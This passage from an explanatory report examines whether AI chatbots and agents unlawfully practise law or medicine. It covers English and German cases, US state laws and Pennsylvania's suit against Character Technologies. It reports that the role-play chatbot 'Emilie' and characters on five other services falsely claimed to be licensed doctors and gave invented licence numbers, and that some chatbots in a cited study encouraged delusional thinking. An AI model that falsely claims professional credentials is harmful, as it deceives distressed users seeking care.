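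The position changes if there is no solicitor. People may conduct their own cases, but the Court of Appeal confirmed that they can't delegate that right to an unauthorised third party. It drew on *Ndole Assets v. Designer M&E Services* (2018), under which anyone may do purely mechanical tasks, such as delivering a letter that contains a claim form. A helper who assumes responsibility for the litigation tasks goes beyond what is allowed, and whether a helper has done so is a question of fact and degree. An agent that picks the defendant, decides when to sue and issues the claim does much more than mechanical work. Its provider might cite terms of service that disclaim all responsibility, but a court would probably care more about what the agent had done. Lady Justice Andrews warned that an unauthorised person still commits an offence if they are really running the case other than on behalf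 of an authorised person (LexisNexis, 2026).

Even the English list is partly unclear. The Act defines the conduct of litigation in three parts. Two are clear and narrow, covering the issuing of proceedings and formal steps such as serving a statement of case. The remaining part covers the "commencement, prosecution and defence" of proceedings, and the Court of Appeal said it couldn't settle what that meant on the arguments before it. The parties largely agreed that seven things probably fall outside the definition, including legal advice about the case, letters to the other side, gathering evidence and instructing experts. An agent could do most of the work in a lawsuit without taking a step that is clearly reserved.

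### Germany's test and the contract generator

Germany uses a general test for legal work outside court. Its Legal Services Act covers "any activity related to the concrete affairs of others" that requires a legal assessment of the individual case. *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* (Meyer and Luz Barreiros, 2025) explains how three courts applied the Act to one product. The Act also covers free services. An unpaid adviser must be qualified or take instruction from someone who is, unless the advice is for family, neighbours or similarly close contacts.

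Smartlaw, a contract generator from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, asked users questions and assembled a contract from stored clauses. The Hamburg bar sued to stop it. In 2019 the Regional Court of Cologne agreed with the bar, because the program produced a document ready to sign and its programmers had done a lawyer's analysis in advance. The American judge in *Janson* had reasoned similarly about LegalZoom.

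The appeal court, and then the Federal Court of Justice in September 2021, held that Smartlaw wasn't providing a legal service. Both thought that Wolters Kluwer wasn't handling anyone's concrete affairs, but for different reasons. The appeal court thought the matter did become concrete, but that the users made it so themselves through their answers. The Federal Court held that the answers never tailored the contract to a concrete case, because the program couldn't ask about special circumstances or go beyond the standard situation. Both courts also found that a fixed scheme of questions and answers involved no legal assessment, and thought users could see that nobody was examining their case.

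These reasons would do little to help the provider of a modern chatbot, because a chatbot doesn't follow a fixed decision tree and can ask follow-up questions and deal with unusual facts. Under the Federal Court's reasoning, software comes closer to being an unlawful legal service the better it tailors its answers to the user. Meyer and Luz Barreiros leave the question of ChatGPT open. Betriebs-Berater (2021) reported that the Hamburg bar had the opposite worry, that the law would no longer offer real protection once publishers could automate complex contracts.

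The courts still stopped Wolters Kluwer from using some of its advertising, which had promised documents of "lawyer quality" for less than a lawyer would charge. As with DoNotPay, the company could keep its product but had to describe it differently. The advertising was also easier to judge than the software, since three courts each used different reasoning to decide what the software did.

### American attempts to narrow the line

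Section 81.101 of the Texas Government Code still contains the broad definition that the court applied in *Parsons*. But the legislature responded to that ruling in 1999, and the section has since excluded the design, publication and sale of books, forms and "computer software, or similar products". According to TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases*, the exclusion applies only if the product carries a clear and conspicuous statement that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice.

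According to an analysis held by the Texas Legislative Reference Library, supporters of the bill argued that there were far too many self-help products for the state's enforcement committee to police, so it singled out the most successful publishers. They also said the committee could still pursue charlatans who impersonated attorneys.

The exemption is very easy to check because an inspector only has to look for the notice. It sets no standard for the advice itself. Its wording also fits products better than agents. A company that sells a chatbot is distributing software, but a company whose agent negotiates with a landlord for a tenant might be providing a service, and the exemption's list of activities doesn't include services.

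North Carolina attached more conditions when it settled a dispute with LegalZoom. A website that generates documents from a customer's answers must register with the state bar and may not disclaim liability. A North Carolina attorney must have reviewed every template, including each part that could appear in the finished document. LegalZoom could meet that condition because it had a finite set of clauses. A language model writes new text each time, so an attorney cannot review every possible part in advance.

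Colorado changed how it enforces its definition of the practice of law without changing the definition. In September 2025 the state's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel adopted a policy of ordinarily not pursuing developers of legal-help tools who meet certain conditions. The developers must be supervised by lawyers and say clearly that they aren't lawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The policy will initially run for three years and is mainly meant to help people who represent themselves.

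*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) recommends that other states consider similar policies but acknowledges their weaknesses. A regulator can withdraw such a policy without legislation. It doesn't bind other enforcers, and a company can't use it as a defence in a civil suit, so it wouldn't have protected OpenAI from Nippon Life's suit. Bednarz and colleagues also want regulators to distinguish tools built for legal problems from general chatbots, which they consider riskier. That would leave the most widely used products outside the policy.

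The best evidence offered for loosening the rules concerns tailoring help to a person's case. The Los Angeles Superior Court redesigned its traffic assistant to look up a driver's actual citation and offer options for that case, and use more than tripled. A family-law chatbot without access to case facts reached only 60% accuracy, too low to deploy. The two tools did different jobs, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a rule against applying law to a person's facts can lead developers to build less useful software.

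### Competing proposals for a new definition

The National Center for State Courts offered states three options in 2025. The first was to expressly permit vetted AI tools and require disclosure and data security. The second was to set up a sandbox, where companies try out otherwise unlawful services under supervision. Utah's Supreme Court opened one in 2020, separately from the state's later Office of AI Policy, and requires participants to report data on consumer harm. The third option was to adopt a rule close to Alaska's, which lets unlicensed people and companies advise the public outside court if they don't hold themselves out as lawyers.

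Butler (2026), in *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations*, describes the last option as confining the rules to human conduct, but that differs from the Alaskan version. A company that advertised a "robot lawyer" and gave legal advice could break the Alaskan version. If the rules applied only to humans, the same company could argue that they didn't cover its software. The Alaskan version is safer because it keeps a limit on what companies may claim and doesn't depend on whether software is a "person".

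Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who specialises in professional responsibility, wants states to copy the Texas exemption. He told the ABA Journal that they could also make developers warn users that the service isn't confidential and creates no attorney-client relationship. IAALS, the Denver institute where Bednarz works, prefers to gather evidence before writing permanent rules. According to Thomson Reuters, the institute's July 2025 proposal starts with experiments, education and consumer protection.

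Developers have reason to want any of these settled soon. Butler reported that Colin Rule, who runs an online dispute-resolution company, said at a webinar that he had once left a market as soon as a state bar wrote to him about unauthorised practice, although no court had ruled against him.

### What a short list leaves unprotected

England's list gives companies more certainty than most American definitions, and it blocks useful help much less often. But Parliament didn't choose the six activities based on where clients suffer most. The list includes administering an oath but not advising a tenant whether to fight an eviction. Nelson quotes the legal scholar Stephen Mayson, who calls the six activities "historical anachronisms" that often came out of political bargaining in past centuries.

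Bad advice can cause harm before anyone performs a reserved act. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant to ignore a court deadline, she may lose her home even though the software filed nothing. In England this would not be a licensing offence, so she would have to rely on contract, negligence or consumer law. But many people have no lawyer. The National Center for State Courts reports that American debt-collection suits can end in default judgment up to 95% of the time, so even imperfect advice to respond could help.

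A short list of reserved acts applies more readily to an AI agent than to a chatbot, because an agent may file or serve documents itself. But letters to the other side are probably unreserved in England, so an agent might bargain away most of a tenant's claim by email without performing a reserved act. An advisory opinion proposed by the Florida Bar would prohibit AI agents from taking depositions or negotiating claims, according to Robert (2026) in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. An auditor could find both acts in a log. The draft also prohibits anything that calls for an attorney's own judgment, which is about as hard to check as the definitions that a short list is supposed to replace.

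## When does a chatbot practise medicine?

A chatbot company is most exposed to medical licensing law when its chatbot claims to be a licensed doctor. It is much less clear when a conversation about symptoms becomes diagnosis or treatment. The leading case began on 1 May 2026, when Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that had given an investigator a false licence number. This appears to be the first time a state medical board has sued a chatbot company under a medical practice act.

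### The conversation with Emilie

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them invented by other users. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users and over 18 million characters.

A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free chatbot account with his government email address. He searched for "psychiatry", got many results and chose Emilie, a chatbot described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help him, it replied that technically it could, because this was "within my remit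 as a Doctor".

The chatbot also told him that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in Britain as a psychiatrist. When he asked if it was licensed in Pennsylvania too, it said yes, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave a licence number, PS306189, that isn't valid for practising medicine in the state.

By 17 April, Emilie had had about 45,500 user interactions. The complaint doesn't explain whether an interaction is a message or a whole conversation, and it doesn't mention anyone else who asked about a licence. The figure shows that the character was popular, but it is poor evidence of how many people took it for a doctor.

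### What the board has to prove

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to practise, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in some other way. Like New York's law, the Act restricts both the practice of medicine and the use of titles.

The board's specific allegations are about holding out. It says that the character used the title of psychiatrist and gave a false licence number, and that each of these amounts to unauthorised practice. The complaint doesn't allege that anything the chatbot told the investigator about depression was wrong or dangerous, though Governor Josh Shapiro called the information "really dangerous" in an interview that the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania publicised.

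Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, thinks the state has little to prove, because a company can break the Act without delivering any clinical care. The board also doesn't need to show that the conduct injured anybody, whereas the law firm that sued DoNotPay did have to show injury. The evidence is simple because the board issues the licences and can look up the number.

It is harder to say who held Emilie out as a doctor. The complaint accuses the company of practising medicine "by allowing" a character to present itself as a doctor, but the sections it quotes forbid practising and holding forth, and don't mention allowing someone else to do so. The complaint also doesn't say who created Emilie. The law firms Dechert and Duane Morris, in *No AI Law, No Problem*, both describe the character as user-created. If they are right, a user probably wrote "Doctor of psychiatry",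 and the company can argue that it only hosted the words. The licence number is better evidence against the company than the title because, unless the user had put it in the character's instructions, the company's own software made it up in reply to a question.

The board asked the court to order Character Technologies to "cease and desist" from the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery, but didn't ask for a fine. The state also announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continued, although the complaint doesn't request one.

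An order that repeated the complaint's wording would leave the company with little idea of what to change. A ban on claiming a licence would be easy to obey and to check. But "the unlawful practice of medicine" also covers conduct, and the complaint doesn't define which conduct counts, so the company would have to work that out for 18 million characters.

### Do disclaimers answer the charge?

Character Technologies told reporters that it doesn't comment on pending litigation. In the company's defence, a spokesperson said that the characters are fictional, created by users, and meant for entertainment and role-play, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. Every chat carries a disclaimer that the character isn't a real person, and the company warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. It may also have free-speech and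 platform-immunity defences.

The defence has some force. An actor who plays a surgeon on television doesn't hold himself out as a surgeon, because the audience knows he is acting. "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a game, and the investigator was also talking through a character he had made. Someone who knows this and asks Emilie for a licence number may only be continuing the story.

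But a television surgeon doesn't respond to a viewer's own symptoms. The investigator described how he felt and asked whether the chatbot was licensed in the state where he lived, much as a user who really wanted to know would. The chatbot gave him a specific false answer. A general notice that everything is fiction only weakly corrects that answer, particularly for someone who is unwell and looking for a psychiatrist.

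The legal effect of a disclaimer depends heavily on the statute. Texas exempts legal software that carries a clear notice. The sections of Pennsylvania's Act that the board relies on have no such exemption, so Character Technologies would have to persuade a judge that the disclaimer changed the meaning of what the chatbot told the investigator. That argument is stronger for the title, which a reader sees as part of a character's description, than for the licence number.

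Cooley warns that a disclaimer can even hurt a company by showing that it knew the law. That matters less here, because the quoted sections don't require the board to prove knowledge. The firm gives sounder advice when it tells companies to enforce their limits through the model and content moderation, and not to rely on notices alone.

### A defendant in bankruptcy

No court had ruled on the allegations when Duane Morris wrote about the case in May, and none seems to have done so by early December 2026. By then the defendant, Character Technologies, was being sold. It had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

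The medical board's suit was probably a small part of those troubles. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August and that its computing costs had long exceeded its revenue. The article draws on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration. Families had also sued over the suicide and self-harm of teenagers who used the service.

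Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so the board can probably continue its lawsuit. The sale may be a bigger obstacle. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its website, apps and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The service will keep running. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

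The board sued Character Technologies, and an order against that company might not bind the new owner without further proceedings. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), forty attorneys general raise a similar worry about the company's restrictions on children's use, which are voluntary and which a buyer could reverse. The notice also mentions characters that pose as doctors and therapists, but the potential violations the states had identified concern consumer protection and privacy. Kentucky's attorney general, who sued the company in January, also relied on consumer and privacy law and didn't plead unlicensed practice.

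### Five more services with false licence numbers

Emilie wasn't unusual among role-playing chatbots. A month after Pennsylvania sued, the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's approach on other services, choosing ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots from online articles and message boards (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). On each service, a reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, typed a description to create a doctor. He then gave the chatbot a list of made-up symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

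Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false number when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made no such claim under the same conditions.

Some of the five results are more damaging than others. Insurance Journal's *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (2026) reports that users of Replika and Nomi must create their own characters. The Replika chatbot at first said it couldn't give medical advice and suggested seeing a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who typed that instruction can hardly be fooled by the licence number. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" is closer to Emilie, because the character already existed and had more than 1,300 followers. Dr. Jenna told the reporter that the symptoms could come from depression.

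Spotlight PA ran a small test, chose the services by popularity and asked leading questions, so its results don't show how often ordinary users encounter a chatbot that falsely claims to be a doctor. Such claims are easy to check, though. The investigator and the reporter each needed only an account, a question about a licence and a way to look up the answer. A regulator could run the same check every week on every large service without asking any company for its records. The behaviour of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also suggests that a company can stop its chatbot from making these claims without having it refuse all health questions.

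### When does a conversation become treatment?

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen argue that the Emilie case will settle little because it is easy. If licensing law applies to any chatbot, it should apply to one that claims a medical degree and invents a licence number. They regard such claims as design mistakes that companies already have good reason to fix, especially now that a medical board has sued over one. Once companies fix them, regulators will have to rely on the other half of the statute and show that a chatbot practised medicine through what it did.

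The paper's estimate of how quickly the false claims will disappear may be too optimistic. Spotlight PA found them on half the services it tried, after the suit had been widely reported. A role-playing service also has a commercial reason to keep them, because its users want the characters to stay in role. But the paper is right that a company can remove the claims fairly cheaply, and that the rest of the conversation could then continue as before.

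The rest of the conversation is particularly hard to classify in mental health, where a psychiatrist learns about symptoms by asking questions and much of the treatment is structured discussion. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen point out that a chatbot can move from ordinary sympathy to assessment and then to therapy without crossing a clear threshold. The usual outward signs of treatment, such as making an appointment, going to a clinic and paying for the visit, are missing too. A chatbot user pays a flat subscription, or nothing, and may use the same chat window for homework.

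Pennsylvania's definition of medicine is too broad to supply the missing threshold. As Cooley quotes it, medicine is the art and science whose objectives are "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". It includes healing "with or without drugs" and excludes only healing by spiritual means or prayer. California's statute at least names some acts, such as diagnosing and prescribing, while Pennsylvania's defines medicine by its purpose. Read literally, the Pennsylvania definition covers talking therapy, but also a sleep app, a running coach and a friend who recommends eating more vegetables. It doesn't mention payment or distinguish general information from advice to one person.

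Defining medical practice by its purpose gives Character Technologies an argument that it lacks on the licence number. It can say that role-play is meant to entertain, so a character that discusses depression isn't practising medicine. The board could reply that a company's stated purpose shouldn't decide the matter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already takes that view in its own field. It works out what a product is for from its design, its advertising and the statements made about it, and software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a device. Cooley thinks these rules could already apply to chatbots, although states have done most of the enforcing so far. Pennsylvania's courts needn't follow the FDA's approach, but doing so would stop a company from avoiding the Act just by labelling its product as entertainment.

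Suppose Emilie had never used a title or claimed a licence. The investigator describes his mood, and Emilie mentions depression. This is close to a health leaflet listing the same symptoms under that heading. Then Emilie offers an assessment and says it could judge whether medication would help him. That looks more like medicine, because the result would depend on his own condition and could lead to a drug. The offer alone might be enough, since the Act also covers an "attempt to offer to practice". But according to the complaint, Emilie never carried out the assessment or recommended a particular drug, and the board didn't base its case on the offer.

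Cooley suggests that a regulator will treat generic tips on managing stress differently from a chatbot that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends a course of treatment. A reviewer could often tell from the transcript whether a chatbot had told a user that he had a particular condition or that he should change a dose. Both are reasonable places to set a limit that can be checked, and neither depends on how the chatbot is described.

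Asking about symptoms is a much worse marker of practising medicine. When someone tells a chatbot he feels empty, it may need to ask whether he is thinking of suicide before it can direct him to the right help. If that question counted as practising medicine, a cautious company would tell its model not to ask. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen cite a study in which some language models and therapy chatbots mishandled psychiatric emergencies and encouraged delusional thinking. A rule that discouraged questions could make mishandled emergencies more common. A ban on false titles would prevent neither failure, because a chatbot can do both without claiming to be a doctor.

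The paper favours new rules for conversational AI over stretching the old definitions further. Some legislatures have begun writing such rules, and in May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft model guidelines on AI tools used in medical practice. Meanwhile, in a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 39% of psychologists reported having patients who used AI to diagnose themselves.

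## What limits have legislatures written for AI in licensed fields?

State legislatures have mostly enacted two kinds of limits on AI in licensed fields. Title rules forbid AI systems from posing as licensed professionals, and mental health rules forbid companies from offering therapy by chatbot. Some legislators have also proposed bills that would apply existing practice restrictions to AI across many professions. New Hampshire's House rejected one such bill in May 2026, and New York's senators narrowed another until it was essentially a title rule.

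### Rules about titles

California's AB 489, which became law in 2025, prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from having it "represent or imply that it is a licensed health care provider" by using prohibited terms, letters or phrases (Helms, *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements*, a 2025 memo to the state's Board of Behavioral Sciences). The ban covers a system's functionality as well as its advertising, according to a law firm's summary, Hooper Lundy's *California passes Legislation Addressing Misrepresentation from Chatbots* (2025). It therefore applies to what a chatbot writes during a conversation.

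A California board would have an easier case than Pennsylvania's medical board has against Character Technologies, because California's AB 489 explicitly covers developers and deployers and the claims their systems make.

The licensing board for the relevant profession enforces AB 489, so a chatbot that posed as both a doctor and a psychologist could come under two boards. Boards mostly regulate their licensees, and a software company has no licence for them to revoke. The Board of Behavioral Sciences was still working out its role in December 2025, when Helms suggested considering AI rules for the board's licensees and recommended an open discussion.

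Oregon's narrower rule forbids nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". The state can easily tell whether a chatbot has used one of those titles. But an AI agent can't pay a fine, so the state would still have to work out which company was responsible.

Tennessee's SB 1580 forbids developers and deployers to advertise or present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one. A federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, would cover more fields by forbidding chatbots to impersonate licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. Rep. Kevin Mullin's office announced the bill in *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (2026).

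### What Illinois and Nevada forbid

Illinois's HB 1806 became law on 1 August 2025 as the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Its purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems", according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*. No individual, corporation or other entity may offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it. A company that sells a therapy chatbot can therefore break the law even if it tells every user that they are talking to software.

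The Act also restricts how licensed therapists use AI. Helms describes two kinds of work they may give it: administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes and using data to track a client's progress. For supplementary support, the therapist must tell the client and get consent. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. If AI drafts a treatment plan, the therapist must review and approve it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

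Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy are exempt. Some Illinois legislators also want to exempt genuine clinical research, arguing in an Illinois General Assembly bill that it can advance knowledge without weakening consumer protection. Without an exemption, a university that tested a therapy chatbot on patients might be offering unlawful therapy, and the state could block the studies that would show whether the ban was justified.

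Nevada's AB 406 took effect on 1 July 2025, a month before the Illinois Act. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) describes its limits on companies as restrictions on the "marketing and programming" of AI systems. The marketing restriction goes slightly further than a title rule. A company may not claim, or program its system to claim, that the system is a therapist or that users can get professional mental health care from it. Under the programming restriction, a company may not program a system to provide services within a mental health professional's scope of practice. WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) describes this ban as applying to systems "designed to provide" such services.

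The programming restriction clearly covers an app built to act as a therapist. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot. OpenAI didn't write a program for treating anxiety, but it trained ChatGPT to respond helpfully on most subjects, and some users will talk about anxiety. Because only the finished marketing is public, an investigator would probably need the company's instructions to the model, its training records or its marketing plans to prove that it designed the chatbot to act as a therapist.

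Companies face a civil penalty of up to $15,000 per violation, according to *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the Nevada branch of the National Association of Social Workers. An early reprint of the bill by the Nevada Legislature let a state agency investigate and sue for the penalty.

A separate rule bars professionals from using AI "in connection with providing professional mental and behavioral health care directly to a patient". A breach is unprofessional conduct, which can lead to discipline. Professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and organising notes, if they check the accuracy of anything it compiles.

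Helms and NASW Nevada read the phrase "in connection with" differently. Helms treats the administrative tasks as the only exceptions. NASW Nevada tells social workers that they can't delegate therapy, assessment or diagnosis to AI but may use AI tools to assist with them. A therapist who asks a model to suggest diagnoses between sessions would be breaking the law on Helms's reading but probably not on NASW Nevada's.

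*Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, argues that AB 406 could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. That depends on whether such a treatment exists or soon will. But a ban on a whole type of service applies to good and bad products alike, so a company can't avoid it just by showing better results than its competitors.

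### Vermont's version and the later bans

Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (November 2026) lists seven states: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws it counts as bans differ in what they restrict. Tennessee's SB 1580 restricts what companies claim about a system, while Vermont's H.816 restricts who may provide the service.

As introduced, Vermont's H.816 forbade companies to offer services that "represent artificial intelligence as providing" therapy, so a company could have argued that it had made no such representation. As passed, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) forbids a corporation or entity to offer mental health services, through AI or otherwise, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved research study.

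Vermont's broad definition of a mental health professional includes psychotherapists without a licence or certificate and "any other professional who provides mental health services". The law's main effect on consumer chatbots is to require a human being.

The definition of mental health services covers only those that diagnose, treat or address someone's condition "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". Therapeutic communication includes clinical support such as "reassurance or empathy" for a person in distress. A therapeutic decision is the final clinical determination about a diagnosis or about starting, changing or ending treatment.

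Suppose a man tells a general chatbot that he hasn't slept properly since his father died, and it replies that this sounds very hard and suggests a breathing exercise. The reply might be therapeutic communication, although the company could deny that it was intended as treatment. But the chatbot hasn't diagnosed him, and a court may well decide that suggesting a breathing exercise isn't a clinical choice of treatment. The company hasn't broken the law if "and" requires both elements, but the reply could be unlawful if a court reads the word more loosely.

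Vermont also gives professionals more freedom than Nevada does. Vermont's professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law if they review and approve the services. These tools include software that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved, provided a professional prescribes or recommends it. These exceptions, along with the one for research, partly answer the complaint that a ban blocks useful treatments. A company can test its product and then reach patients through a professional, but it can't sell the service directly to them.

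A violation counts as a breach of Vermont's Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general and private parties can sue. The legislature asked the state's AI advisory council to report by 15 January 2027 on how mental health professionals should use AI and whether the law needs further changes.

Bills in other states have used parts of the same model. According to Helms, Pennsylvania's proposed HB 1993 would combine Illinois's consent requirements with restrictions on AI providers like Nevada's. She says Florida's HB 281 would restrict only licensed and registered professionals. It would stop a psychologist from using AI for most work with a patient but would not prevent a company from selling that patient a chatbot.

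### New York's "substantive response" test

New York's S7263 started as a much broader restriction on professional practice. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would be unlawful practice if a human did it. It covered law and the professions in thirteen articles of the state's Education Law, including medicine and engineering. The first Assembly version, shown on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025) page, would also have banned "any medical or psychological advice", even advice that a human could give without a licence.

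A proprietor was anyone who owned, operated or deployed a chatbot to interact with users. The definition excluded outside developers that licensed their technology to a proprietor. OpenAI, for example, would have been the proprietor of ChatGPT, but a pharmacy chain that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model would have been the proprietor of that chatbot.

Anyone could sue a proprietor for actual damages, and a person who proved a wilful violation could also recover costs and legal fees. A proprietor couldn't escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot. The Texas exemption for legal software, by contrast, requires only a clear notice.

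Oliver Roberts, a law professor, attacked nearly all of this in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He thought it incoherent to ask whether a reply would be unlawful if a machine were a natural person. But software can't commit a licensing offence, and the hypothetical gets around that by having the judge ignore that the speaker is software and look at what it did. His complaint about vagueness is stronger. The bill didn't define "substantive" or explain what it meant to "permit" a response, and it left the rest to New York's broad definitions of professional practice.

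Roberts also objected that the bill exempted the developers with the most control over a model's behaviour. His example, ChatGPT, doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI itself runs ChatGPT for the public. The objection applies better to the pharmacy chain, which may have little control over how the model was trained. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* points out that several companies might qualify as proprietors of one chatbot, and the bill didn't explain how to divide liability among them.

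The industry objected mainly to the bill's breadth. In a letter of 16 March, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) warned that the bill could stop a chatbot from explaining a lab result, describing how a medicine works or summarising a clause in a lease, all of which New Yorkers can find in a library. The association also complained that people could sue without showing actual harm, but this is hard to reconcile with a clause that let them recover "actual damages".

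The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had given her answer ten days earlier in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026). She wrote that users could still ask questions and get general information and advice, as long as the chatbot didn't present itself as a licensed professional. She compared a chatbot that invents a medical licence to a person who impersonates a doctor.

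Gonzalez was describing a narrower bill than the one she had introduced. Under the original text, a violation didn't require a false claim, so a chatbot that repeatedly said it wasn't a doctor could still have broken the rule. The Business Council of New York State made the same point in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* and asked her to limit the ban to impersonation.

A committee of the state bar backed the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but worried that covering so many professions at once would make it hard to enforce and might discourage legitimate uses. The committee recommended starting with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and noted that other states had often begun with mental health. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional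 Advice*, thought the bill might increase lawsuits more than it would reduce unlicensed practice.

### The amended New York bill

On 26 May 2026 the New York State Senate replaced the "substantive response" test. Under the amended text, an operator may not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would be unlawful for a human. New York already makes it a crime to use a protected title falsely, so a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist would meet the new test whatever advice it gave. Explaining a lab result without claiming a title would not meet it.

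The amendment also removed the private right to sue. The attorney general could instead seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and would run a website for complaints. Operators still couldn't rely on a disclaimer, and outside developers were still exempt.

The bill presumes that an operator knows a chatbot can't lawfully practise a profession, but not that the operator knows what its chatbot is claiming. A company with millions of user-made characters could argue that it didn't know a particular one was claiming to be a doctor. Complaints to the attorney general would help, because a company could hardly claim not to know about a character after the state had forwarded it a complaint.

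The other provision protects an operator if the impersonation results from "a user intentionally circumventing the terms of service" or the operator's safeguards. That seems fair when someone tricks a chatbot into calling itself a doctor, but the user who breaks the terms may not be the one the chatbot misleads. If a company's terms forbid medical characters and somebody creates one anyway, the company might escape liability for the character's conversations with thousands of other people. A court could reasonably hold that the company permits such a character by leaving it online, but the text doesn't settle this.

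The Senate sent the amended bill to the Rules Committee on 5 June without holding a final vote on it, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The original bill had gone to the same committee in June 2025. On 1 June, the Assembly's companion bill reached the last stage before a vote.

### Why New Hampshire rejected SB 640

New Hampshire's SB 640 had a general part and a mental health part. The general part, as reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *SB640 (2026) Detail* (2026), covered every profession that the state's Office of Professional Licensure and Certification licenses. Anyone who did licensed work without a licence, or claimed to be qualified for it, would have faced a fixed penalty of $10,000 per violation, which the office couldn't have reduced for a minor breach.

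The general part of the bill didn't mention AI, although the title did. That part applied to "individuals and entities", which would have included AI companies, but it didn't define when a company practises a profession through its software. A court would have had to work that out from each profession's existing definition.

The mental health part did name AI, and it was stricter than Vermont's law because it would have banned unlicensed "therapeutic communication" even when no therapeutic decision was involved. The definition included offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological distress". On a literal reading, the chatbot that comforted the grieving man would have broken the rule. A volunteer on a telephone helpline might have broken it too, because the ban also applied to people and exempted only religious counselling and peer support from people with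 similar experiences.

The Senate passed the bill on 12 March 2026. A House committee then voted 11 to 1 to recommend rejecting it, and the House rejected it by voice vote on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *SB640-FN* (2026).

The committee's report in the New Hampshire General Court's House Record cites the "extreme technical complexity" of regulating AI within professional scopes of practice. The committee feared that broad definitions and rigid consent requirements would block low-risk diagnostic tools and administrative software that professionals already used. It also expected the technology to change faster than the statute and thought unclear rules would burden the licensing office.

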